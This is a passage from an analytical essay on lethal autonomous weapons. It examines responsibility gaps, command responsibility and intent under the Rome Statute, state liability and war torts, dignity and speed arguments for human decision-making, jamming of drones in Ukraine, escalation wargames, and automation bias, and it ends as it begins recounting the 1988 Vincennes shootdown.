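| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Move risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove it for half, halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

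Moving risk to a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of the others. The last policy also spreads risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before, so nobody has a strong complaint. Simpson and Müller think robots can be like this policy. Robots are acceptable in this respect only if enemy civilians' risk of unjust death is lower when robots fight too than when only humans fight, and is as low as the technology allows. Governments would have to set the required standard, test each type of weapon and license it.

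Sparrow could accept much of this, since he allowed for accidents. The dispute is then whether a death caused by such a machine is an accident, like a bridge collapse, or the result of a choice for which someone should be held responsible.

The error rates are a more practical problem. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there is no agreement on what error rate is acceptable, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Without those statistics, nobody can show that *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁. The comparison can also use the wrong alternative. In case B, a drone that may not choose a target alone turns back and poses no risk to the families. A commander cannot justify the strike by saying that a human pilot would have made more mistakes, unless a human pilot would otherwise have attacked.

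### The debate since Oimann's survey

Oimann sorted writers on responsibility gaps by whether they think the gaps exist, regard them as a new moral problem, and believe they can be closed. She found that much of the disagreement comes from people discussing different things. Those who believe in the gap mean only that nobody who used the weapon is individually and morally responsible, in retrospect, for a particular outcome. Critics often reply that a designer or an official had duties beforehand. That may be true, but a designer's responsibility for the design does not automatically become responsibility for the attack. The two are harder to separate with autonomous weapons because developers now make some of the targeting decisions that users once made.

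Oimann also rejects several proposed solutions. Recorders and explainable software can show what caused a death, but not who deserves blame. Some authors would sanction the machine itself by restricting its use or rewriting its code, but she thinks this misdescribes present technology. Others treat humans and robots as a team for which the humans are responsible because they supervise it. She considers this more promising but fears that a commander could be blamed merely because of rank. She concludes that the literature offers no single answer.

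More recent work focuses less on whether a responsibility gap is possible in principle. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave a *larger* gap than human soldiers do. Soldiers already leave one, he argued, because nobody prosecutes a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. In her reply, Bo agrees that this gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She also rejects setting human error against machine error, because people choose the training data and target profiles, software then shapes what officers see and decide, and human and machine mistakes compound each other.

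Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of ordinary air strikes, in which everyone involved can already feel blameless when civilians die. The targeting specialist feels that the commander pressed for an optimistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes that the strike rested on good intelligence. Autonomy adds more people and software to this chain of decisions. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise sees the most pressing danger in commanders who treat machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement.

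This shift seems justified. The claim that responsibility is *impossible* is weak for weapons like those in service, because people who release a badly understood weapon are to blame for that, and a rare failure of a well-tested one resembles other accidents of war. The claim that responsibility will be *missing* is much stronger, because it depends on the law and on how armed forces divide knowledge and authority.

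### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Command responsibility looks like the natural legal remedy, since it already makes superiors criminally liable for acts they did not commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander is liable when all of the following hold:

- Forces under the commander's effective command or authority and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
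- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The older rule is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 86 does not absolve superiors of responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded that it was coming, and did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it. Article 87 also requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, make sure that those under their command know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

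These provisions do not fit a drone. Only a person can commit a war crime, as the Geneva Graduate Institute points out. If the drone in case B hits civilians, there may have been no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could be liable. Most of a commander's duties, such as instructing subordinates in the Geneva Conventions or court-martialing them, also make no sense for a machine. Commanders shape their soldiers' conduct by training them, but how a weapon behaves depends mostly on engineers the commander has never met.

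Command responsibility still applies to the people around the machine. If a lieutenant deliberately programs a drone to attack ambulances, the lieutenant commits a crime, and a captain who should have known and did nothing may also be liable. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposed the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. A legislature could also use it as a model for a new offence, committed when commanders release a weapon that they should have known would strike unlawfully and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. That would punish negligence, but it would be odd to do so only when the weapon is autonomous and let an equally careless artillery officer go free.

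### Crimes of intent and accidents

If nobody else committed a crime, a prosecutor must show that the commander or the operator committed one personally. War crimes in the conduct of hostilities mostly require intent. The Rome Statute covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and against medical vehicles that display the protective emblem. It also covers launching an attack knowing that it *will* cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under the general rule in Article 30, a person intends a result if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

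States deliberately excluded accidents from these definitions because they wanted to punish soldiers who attack civilians, not those who misidentify a target in good faith. This makes it much harder to convict users of autonomous weapons, who typically know that an attack might hit civilians but not that it will. Bo notes that the ICC has required direct intent for attacks on civilians.

| What the commander in case B thought | Mental element | Enough for the crime of attacking civilians? |
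|---|---|---|
| "I want it to hit the ambulance" | Purpose | Yes |
| "It will certainly hit civilians" | Knowledge | Doubtful at the ICC, which has required direct intent |
| "It may well hit civilians, and I will take the chance" | Recklessness | Not at the ICC; yes under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law |
| Nothing, but a careful officer would have seen the danger | Negligence | No |
| Careful and reasonable, but wrong | No fault | No |

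Recklessness means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for people who foresee a harm and accept it. ICC judges at first disagreed about whether this was enough under Article 30 and later excluded it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was more flexible. It held in 2003 that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

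If recklessness were enough for guilt everywhere, the law could hold responsible a commander who knows that families are on the road and disregards the danger to them, but fewer others than one might hope. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, even lower standards such as recklessness would go unmet in most situations where humans and machines work together. Recklessness requires a person to have perceived the risk, and working with a machine changes what people perceive. Lowering the standard to negligence would cover people who never thought about the risk, but it would also expose soldiers to prison for errors of judgement under fire, which few governments would accept.

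People who supervise weapons are also hard to hold responsible, because their fault is usually that they failed to act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) considers a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator who fails to stop it. The Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission, so even an operator who saw the danger and let the attack continue might escape conviction. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing failures of supervision and the taking of foreseeable risks. As of 2025, she knew of no war crimes prosecution anywhere over an autonomous weapon or an AI-supported targeting system.

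### States and "war torts"

Under the customary rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Since soldiers launched the drone, their state can hardly attribute the attack to anyone else.

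A victim must still show that the state broke a rule. Many lawyers think that a reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the law of war. If a commander took every feasible precaution before a drone strike, the state may have done nothing unlawful. Victims also have few places to bring a claim. In most cases only governments can bring international claims, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from lawsuits in Italian courts even for Nazi war crimes. States sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of Iranians who died when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988.

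In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by the autonomous weapons they use, whether or not anyone was at fault. National legal systems distinguish crimes, which deserve punishment, from torts, which are wrongs that require compensation. A driver can owe damages for an accident without being a criminal. Crootof argued that international law has war crimes but no developed equivalent for torts. The use of an autonomous weapon can lead to a serious violation without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended her proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks and from weapons of every kind.

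War torts would put the cost of each failure on the government that chooses the weapon, tests it and controls the records. That would give the government a reason to buy better drones and restrict their use. Victims would not need to prove what an officer was thinking, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

The proposal needs a tribunal or claims commission that states would have to accept, and the strongest military powers have the most to lose. A rich state might also treat compensation as a price and not change its conduct. Oimann raises a more fundamental objection. Drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, she argues that people want wrongdoers punished, and that money does not close this "retribution gap". In some accidents no one has done wrong, so no one deserves the punishment people want. Even so, war torts, like any other compensation from a state, could accompany final human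 responsibility but not replace it.

### The drone hits an ambulance

Suppose the drone in case B continues on its own after losing its link. Its software mistakes an ambulance for an artillery truck because the two share a chassis, and three people die. Who is responsible for their deaths depends on facts that none of the rules specify.

The programmers trained the software on pictures of military trucks and included few of ambulances. If they warned the army that the software confused the two, the army took over the risk. If they hid the failure, they are morally to blame, perhaps more than anyone else. A war crimes charge would still be far-fetched, because they did not want an ambulance hit and did their work years earlier. The relatives could try to sue the manufacturer, but in the United States a company generally has a defence if it followed reasonably precise government specifications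 and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

The crew approved the mission but did not choose the ambulance as a target, and they could not stop the attack after the link failed. They are responsible if, without authority, they set the drone to continue alone, or if they launched it after seeing that the jamming would make supervision impossible. Otherwise, they lacked control when the drone attacked, and they could not be guilty of an offence of failing to intervene because they had no way to do so.

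The commander's position varies most:

- If the commander studied the tests, set a narrow area and a short time limit, and had good intelligence that no civilians were using the road, he or she must explain the decision but probably deserves no blame.
- If the commander never asked what the drone would do without a link, that was negligent. It could justify dismissal or a charge under military law, but it is not a war crime.
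- If the commander knew that families were leaving in similar trucks and released the drone regardless, that was reckless. Blame is clear, but at the ICC a conviction would remain doubtful unless the prosecutor could prove an intention to attack civilians, or knowledge that clearly excessive harm would follow.

The state is responsible if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, which seems likely in all but the first of these versions. Only a war torts system would require it to pay in the first version as well.

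An attack by a crewed aircraft suggests what would happen in practice. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and fired on it, killing 42 people. The American military blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures. It disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Nobody faced criminal charges. The law's difficulty with accidents therefore predates autonomous weapons, as Heller says, though in Kunduz investigators could at least question the people who had chosen the target.

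### The moral crumple zone

The law may hold no one responsible, but institutions under pressure often find someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can be blamed for a failure over which he or she had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

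Elish developed the idea partly from the history of aviation. Bo cites her finding that as automatic systems took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot. When supposedly foolproof equipment failed, the nearest operators took the blame. Bo sees a similar tendency in some accidents with self-driving cars. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the company's weak safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers.

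The crew in case B could easily be blamed in the same way. Their names are in the mission log and they pressed the launch button, while the decision to buy a drone that confuses ambulances with artillery trucks was spread over years of meetings. An officer who approves targets at a pace others set is just as exposed to blame. Requiring a human to approve each attack could make this worse if it provides someone to blame without giving that person the time or information to refuse.

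Moving blame up the chain of command does not automatically make it fair. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard suggest that armed forces should use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility in advance for outcomes that nobody could predict or intend. They call this a "moral gambit", according to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to their proposal. Such a promise has value when a minister or general makes it freely and can cancel the mission. A captain whose superiors expect a signature before every launch has little choice, and investigators would mainly use the signature to decide whom to blame.

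## Whether a person must make the decision: dignity, accuracy and speed

If a general accepts responsibility in advance for everything a drone does, somebody is answerable. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object, because they think that a person must make the decision to kill and that punishing someone afterwards cannot make up for a decision nobody made. If they are right, answerability is not enough, and prior authorisation may not be enough either.

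### Killing as a judgement

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave this view a legal form:

1. Killing in war is lawful only if the attacker has judged that the target is legitimate and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
2. This judgement interprets the law in a particular situation and is not a calculation.
3. Only a responsible human being can make it, and can delegate it only to another responsible human being.
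4. A person must therefore make an informed decision before each use of lethal force.

Asaro supports the second premise with the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. Their actions must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. A soldier who sees a man carrying a crate into a house that fighters use has to work out what is in the crate, what it is for and whether the man has any choice. Asaro contrasts this with chess, whose rules leave nothing to interpret.

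The third premise comes from how armies delegate authority. It passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and every level has a person who can bear responsibility and whom a superior must oversee. A machine cannot take a place in that chain. Asaro therefore separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it should decide. If software became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, he would have it advise the soldiers.

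Asaro thinks a person's approval is enough only if that person has training, information and time to deliberate. Someone who must quickly confirm a stream of targets on a screen "may be no better than an automaton", he writes, and he considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council that a person must make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Because machines have no morality and cannot die, he held, they should not have the power of life and death over anyone, including enemy soldiers. Heyns considered this argument overriding. If he is right, a weapon that makes the decision itself cannot be justified, however competent it is technically.

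Heyns added that soldiers sometimes show mercy the law does not require, and that a machine calibrated to the legal minimum never would. He also credited the founding of the United Nations, and the decades without a world war that followed, to leaders who had personally made the central decisions of the world wars. This second argument is weaker, because people had also made every decision that led to those wars.

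The dignity argument makes two claims, according to the computer scientist Sharkey (2018) in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, which takes them from a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. One is that attackers have a duty to base any killing on human judgement. The other is that victims have a right not to die by a machine's decision, because they cannot appeal to a machine's humanity. The claim about victims covers more than its supporters want, because people bombed from the air at night cannot appeal to anyone either. The claim about attackers is easier to limit to autonomous weapons.

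The ICRC's position is narrower than Asaro's or Heyns's. In its main paper on the subject, the ICRC argues only from the law, which presupposes human judgement about each situation, although it also lists the moral agency of users and the dignity of targets among its concerns. In August 2026 it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. One of its experts said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons but allow others under strict limits, so a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles without anyone approving each shot.

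The ICRC's proposal would allow a weapon to attack a tank that matches its target profile, even though a tank usually has three or four people inside. If dignity forbids a machine to select a soldier on foot, it seems that it should also forbid a machine to select a tank with soldiers inside. The ICRC's practical reasons better explain why it treats people and tanks differently. A tank is still a military object when the weapon arrives, but a soldier may have surrendered or been wounded in the meantime. The ICRC also finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using a weapon that targets people would not create a serious risk of breaking the law.

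### Shells and mines do not deliberate either

Neither an artillery shell nor a drone has any regard for human life. The usual reply, that the gunner deliberated before firing, holds only when the gunner aims at something in particular. Artillery crews also fire at a map square because the enemy is probably there, and then nobody considers the individuals who die. The crew choose a place, a time and a kind of target, much as a commander does when launching a Harpy loitering munition. The commander leaves more undecided, and for longer, but the difference is one of degree.

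Mines are a closer comparison, because the victim sets them off and no person makes a decision at that moment. Supporters of the dignity argument can accept this comparison. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns wrote that the wrongness of giving machines such power was among the reasons states banned landmines. The ICRC explains the ban on anti-personnel mines by their indiscriminate effects. If a mine could reliably recognise soldiers, Heyns's reason for banning it would still apply even though the ICRC's would not.

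The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey calls the main critic of the dignity argument, objects to what he considers inflated uses of the word. For him, dignity belongs to individuals and amounts to a short list of basic rights, such as not being severely humiliated and not being used merely as a means. He accepts that unpredictable weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate these rights, but argues that missiles with a human at the controls could do the same. In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop collected the claims of Asaro, Heyns and others and found that they do not explain enough. If dignity means the capacity to govern one's own life, any weapon that kills violates it.

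*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban need to identify a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. They have struggled to agree on one. The obvious candidates fail because other forms of attack share them. Shelling a map square also kills people whom nobody chose individually, and the victims of high-altitude bombing cannot plead with the attacker either.

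Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend human dignity but are not unique in this, and that dignity is not the most compelling reason to ban them. She prefers to argue that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants or understand what people are doing. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer warn that this argument would make the weapons acceptable once machines could tell civilians from combatants. They would put dignity first. AI has advanced a great deal since Sharkey wrote, and current models can often describe what the people in a picture are doing, which makes her preferred argument a less secure basis for a permanent ban. Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility started much of this debate, argues in *Robots and respect* that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have claimed,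 but is sufficient to demand a ban.

Evidence cannot settle most of the dispute over dignity. Surveys could show that people find such weapons repugnant, and psychologists could measure the fear of those who live under them, but neither would prove that a death is worse because a machine selected the victim. The dignity argument also lacks a principle that explains why using the drone is wrong but using a howitzer is not. Suppose that in some campaign human decisions would kill ten civilians by mistake and machine decisions would kill seven. Anyone who treats dignity as overriding must accept the three additional deaths, even though those three people had dignity too.

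### Machines without fear or anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that autonomous weapons could break the law less often than soldiers do, though he does not claim that they would be perfect. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, exhaustion or a desire for revenge, none of which a machine feels. A machine also has no need to protect itself. As Heyns reports the argument, a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once to survive, while a robot can move closer and return fire only if the stranger shoots first. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that they forbid.

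Russia has also made this claim in diplomacy. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate in Geneva said in September 2026, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the kinds of harm the law of war is meant to limit. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on them.

Arkin's claims about human soldiers are well supported. He cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army's medical service. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those who reported a lot of anger were roughly twice as likely to have done so. But fear and anger do not explain every unlawful or mistaken attack. The crew that fired on the hospital in Kunduz had misidentified the building,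 and a machine without emotions could have made the same attack if it had the same wrong information.

The part about machines needs a comparison that nobody has published. Researchers would give soldiers and machines the same task in the same surroundings, with an enemy who tries to deceive both, and count how many civilians and surrendering soldiers each hits. Bo complains that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so even the human half of the comparison is missing. For machines, Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated their governor in simulation.

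Wargames cannot supply the missing evidence on accuracy. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, added remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and its statistics for each exchange of fire. This is a reasonable way to explore tactics, but when designers choose a vehicle's accuracy, the game cannot be used to find out how accurate a real one would be.

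Proportionality is harder still to measure. The roboticist Noel Sharkey separates an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and angle of attack that will kill the fewest children in a school next to a target, and software may well do this better than an officer. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth attacking at all with the school there. That question has no agreed right answer, so no one can calculate an error rate for it. Even perfect evidence about distinction would not settle the dispute over proportionality.

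Accuracy per attack also doesn't measure total harm to civilians, which depends on how many attacks there are. Heyns warned that autonomous weapons might cause fewer casualties in each conflict but more overall, because governments that risk no soldiers may fight more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and hits civilians in 5 per cent of them, which is five strikes. If autonomous weapons cut that rate to 2 per cent but are so cheap and safe to use that the army carries out 400 strikes, it hits civilians in eight.

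Asaro also replies that remote control already removes soldiers from danger, and with it many of the pressures that Arkin describes, without handing the decision to software. He adds that any system good enough to decide could advise a person instead. Using the system as an adviser is attractive when there is time, but it assumes that the person will notice when the advice is wrong, and people who supervise machines often do not. If tests showed that human review made the results worse, Asaro would keep it anyway, but Arkin would presumably drop it. Heyns mentions lawyers who go further and suggest that armies might have a duty to use the more accurate machine, as some human rights groups once said of precision bombs.

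On present evidence, machines are probably the more lawful choice for some narrow tasks, such as shooting back at whatever fires on a base in open country. There is no comparable evidence that they are the more lawful choice on a street where some of the fighters wear civilian clothes. Heyns made nearly the same distinction in 2013.

### Eighty-three seconds

The argument from speed requires only that a person be too slow, not that machines be wiser or more accurate than people. In case A, six objects are approaching the frigate at 300 metres a second from 25 kilometres away. That distance is realistic for missiles that skim the waves, because the curvature of the earth hides an object 3 metres above the water from a radar 20 metres above it until the object is about 25 kilometres away.

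The other figures here are illustrative. The ship fires two interceptors at each missile in case one misses, which makes twelve engagements. The last must start 20 seconds before impact. An officer approves the engagements one at a time and needs 15 seconds for each, longer than the ten seconds allowed when the case was first described.

- Time to impact: 25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds
- Time available for approvals: 83 − 20 = 63 seconds
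- Engagements approved: 63 ÷ 15 = 4.2, so 4 of the 12

At best, four missiles each face a single interceptor and two face none. The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Time for approvals | Engagements approved in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 seconds | 4 of 12 |
| Each approval takes 5 seconds | 63 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Three officers divide the work | 63 seconds | 12 of 12 |
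| An aircraft detects the missiles at 50 km | 147 seconds | 9 of 12 |
| The missiles fly at 900 metres a second | 8 seconds | 0 of 12 |
| One approval covers the whole group | 63 seconds | 12 of 12, after 15 seconds |

A requirement to approve each attack fails under the original assumptions, and each way of making it workable has drawbacks. An officer who takes five seconds per engagement is close to the button-presser whom Asaro calls an automaton. Using three officers requires three consoles and a reliable way to avoid approving the same shot twice. Approving the group as a whole is quick and sensible, but the officer no longer confirms each target separately. Group approval is closer to Article 36's idea of one attack on several objects.

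Prior authorisation still works, because the limits the captain set on entering the strait apply however fast the missiles are. The captain also remains answerable, having chosen the automatic mode, and can explain why. The right to interrupt remains but is weaker. Heyns observed that a supervisor's power to override may mean little when the machine acts in fractions of a second on information the supervisor cannot see. The officer on the frigate can still switch off the automatic mode if an airliner strays into the area, but cannot examine twelve engagements one by one.

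One naval incident gives the argument some support. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, although the two countries were not at war. The crew had not set the ship's close-in gun to fire automatically. Lack of time was not their only problem, since they had been tracking the aircraft and did not expect it to attack. But if a ship's defences cannot fire until a person recognises the danger, they may fire too late.

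The argument from speed supports automatic fire only against fast-arriving threats. These are usually missiles with nobody on board, so speed and dignity conflict less often than the debate would lead one to expect. Even Asaro, who wants a human decision in every case, lists anti-ballistic missile defences among the borderline systems that a treaty might exempt. Nuclear decisions can be just as hurried, but for other reasons.

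### When the link fails

The crew in case B have plenty of time but no connection. Heyns noted in 2013 that governments have an incentive to build weapons that can keep working when communications fail behind enemy lines. The war in Ukraine has greatly strengthened that incentive, because both sides jam the radio links on which small attack drones depend. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, though not the only one.

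Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drone attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Typically, the pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is worst.

These figures are good evidence that losing the link defeats many attacks, but weak evidence that a machine should choose what to attack, because they measure whether drones reached their targets and not whether the targets were lawful. And if the pilot has already picked out the vehicle, a person has approved the attack before the link fails. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already defined. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical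 fibre that trails behind them. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot stays in control until impact without relying on a rule, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Neither remedy works in some cases, such as case B, where the crew lose contact before they have chosen a truck. If the drone must always turn back, the enemy can protect its artillery just by jamming the approach. Anyone who insists on approval of each attack has to accept this military disadvantage. Prior authorisation would avoid it only where the commander has good reason to think that only the enemy is driving such trucks, which is not true of this road.

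### The fear that a rival will delegate first

Governments also worry about what others will do. If one navy lets software fire while its opponent waits for officers, the slower side may lose its ships before it decides. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC said in August 2026 that "a race towards greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well under way", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

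How hard such a race is to stop depends on what the competitors want. Some governments may prefer to delegate decisions to machines, whatever their rivals do, because they see an advantage in it. These governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best for itself by delegating but both end up less safe than if neither had. Other governments may be content to keep people in charge as long as their rivals do the same. They need only assurance that their rivals are doing so, which inspections or shared rules could provide.

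It is difficult to verify that a rival requires a person to approve each shot, because inspectors may be unable to tell from the hardware, and a software update can quickly change the setting. A government that cannot tell which setting its rival uses may assume that the rival's weapons fire without approval. Measuring the pressure to delegate the decision to machines would require knowing how rival forces have configured their weapons, which armed forces keep secret. Public statements about a race show that officials feel this pressure, but not that the first side to delegate would win.

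Asaro rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are inevitable. He argues that people often call an invention inevitable only because it happened, and that building a weapon is different from adopting it widely. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon, but they made both less profitable to produce and more damaging to a user's reputation. Asaro was answering the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who expected autonomous weapons to arrive in small steps and thought a ban unworkable. Much of what they expected has happened since 2012, so a ban today would have to remove weapons already in service as well as prevent new ones.

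The advantage of delegating first may also be temporary. Heyns expected that other states would develop their own autonomous weapons and that armed groups might acquire them. A state has reason to match a rival's decision to delegate only where speed decides the outcome. If another navy automates its missile defence, a frigate needs an equally fast defence, but this is not a reason for an army to let its drones choose which trucks to attack.

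### Accidents that become wars

Speed helps a ship survive, but it can also start a fight that neither government wants. Asaro compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent. Prices began to recover after a safeguard at a Chicago exchange halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, but no outside authority can halt a clash between two navies in a strait.

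In a version of case A, the frigate's software mistakes a stray civilian drone for an attack and fires an interceptor at it. Software ashore classifies the interceptor as an attack on the coast and fires at the frigate. If the frigate's captain has also delegated return fire, the ship then destroys the launch site. Every system has stayed within limits its own commander understood and approved. Within two or three minutes, each government has evidence of what looks like a deliberate attack by the other.

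The time calculation leaves out a problem with prior authorisation. A captain can understand the limits of the frigate's weapons without knowing the limits of the systems those weapons may encounter. Heyns pointed out in 2013 that autonomous systems become harder to predict when they interact. Limits that are sound for each side's systems alone can therefore be dangerous when those systems meet.

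Automatic return fire would also take away the time leaders use to decide against retaliating. In a few minutes, officials can ask whether a shot was a mistake, call the other government, or visibly choose not to respond. President Trump used such a pause when he called off the strike on Iran in 2019. The political scientist Johnson argues that replacing human empathy and intuition with machines in strategic decisions would be "fundamentally destabilizing". For the frigate, the danger comes mostly from delegating the strike on the launch site. Shooting down a missile over open water kills nobody and lets the two governments decide what to do next.

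The best-known attempt to study this is *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They ran a wargame, in which people play the governments and forces of an imagined conflict, to learn how AI and autonomous systems might change deterrence and escalation in conventional crises. The players had both crewed and uncrewed systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them.

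The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signaled resolve by changing how freely their machines could act. Crewed forces appeared to deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an opponent who attacks them has to kill people. Yet replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The researchers concluded from the game and their wider analysis that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

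The finding about settings is worrying because the players were making their own forces more dangerous to convince opponents of their resolve. Raising a weapon's autonomy shows resolve because it makes the weapon harder to restrain. The signal also works only if the opponent notices it, and a change in software is hard to notice.

RAND rightly describes the report as exploratory. One game can show that fast machines could lead to unwanted escalation, but not how likely that is. The designers had to decide how the imagined machines would behave, and the players knew that nobody would die. Most importantly, no second group played the same crisis with people approving every shot, so the escalation might have happened anyway. The researchers asked for more games with other scenarios.

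CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later experiment that did have comparison groups, a randomised trial of crisis simulations that the CSIS Futures Lab ran in early 2023. The players faced a rival great power and were uncertain how far it had integrated AI. Varying the level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy, and they generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders reckless. It does not refute the RAND result, because the CSIS games tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's technology, whereas RAND's players had machines that could act before anyone responded.

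A separate RAND brief for the US Air Force concluded that a single technology typically enables deterrence failure but is not its main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate the classic sources of failure. Those sources are already present in the strait because the two governments have exchanged threats and each may expect the other to shoot first. Researchers could test whether automatic fire makes war more likely there by playing the same crisis many times, with some teams assigned automatic return fire and others required to wait for an officer.

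## Whether people who supervise machines really decide

An officer who must approve each shot is a safeguard only if he or she can tell a right decision from a wrong one in the time available. Every interpretation of final human responsibility depends to some degree on people having this ability.

The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. People can also misread correct output, which led an American warship to shoot down an airliner in 1988.

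### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

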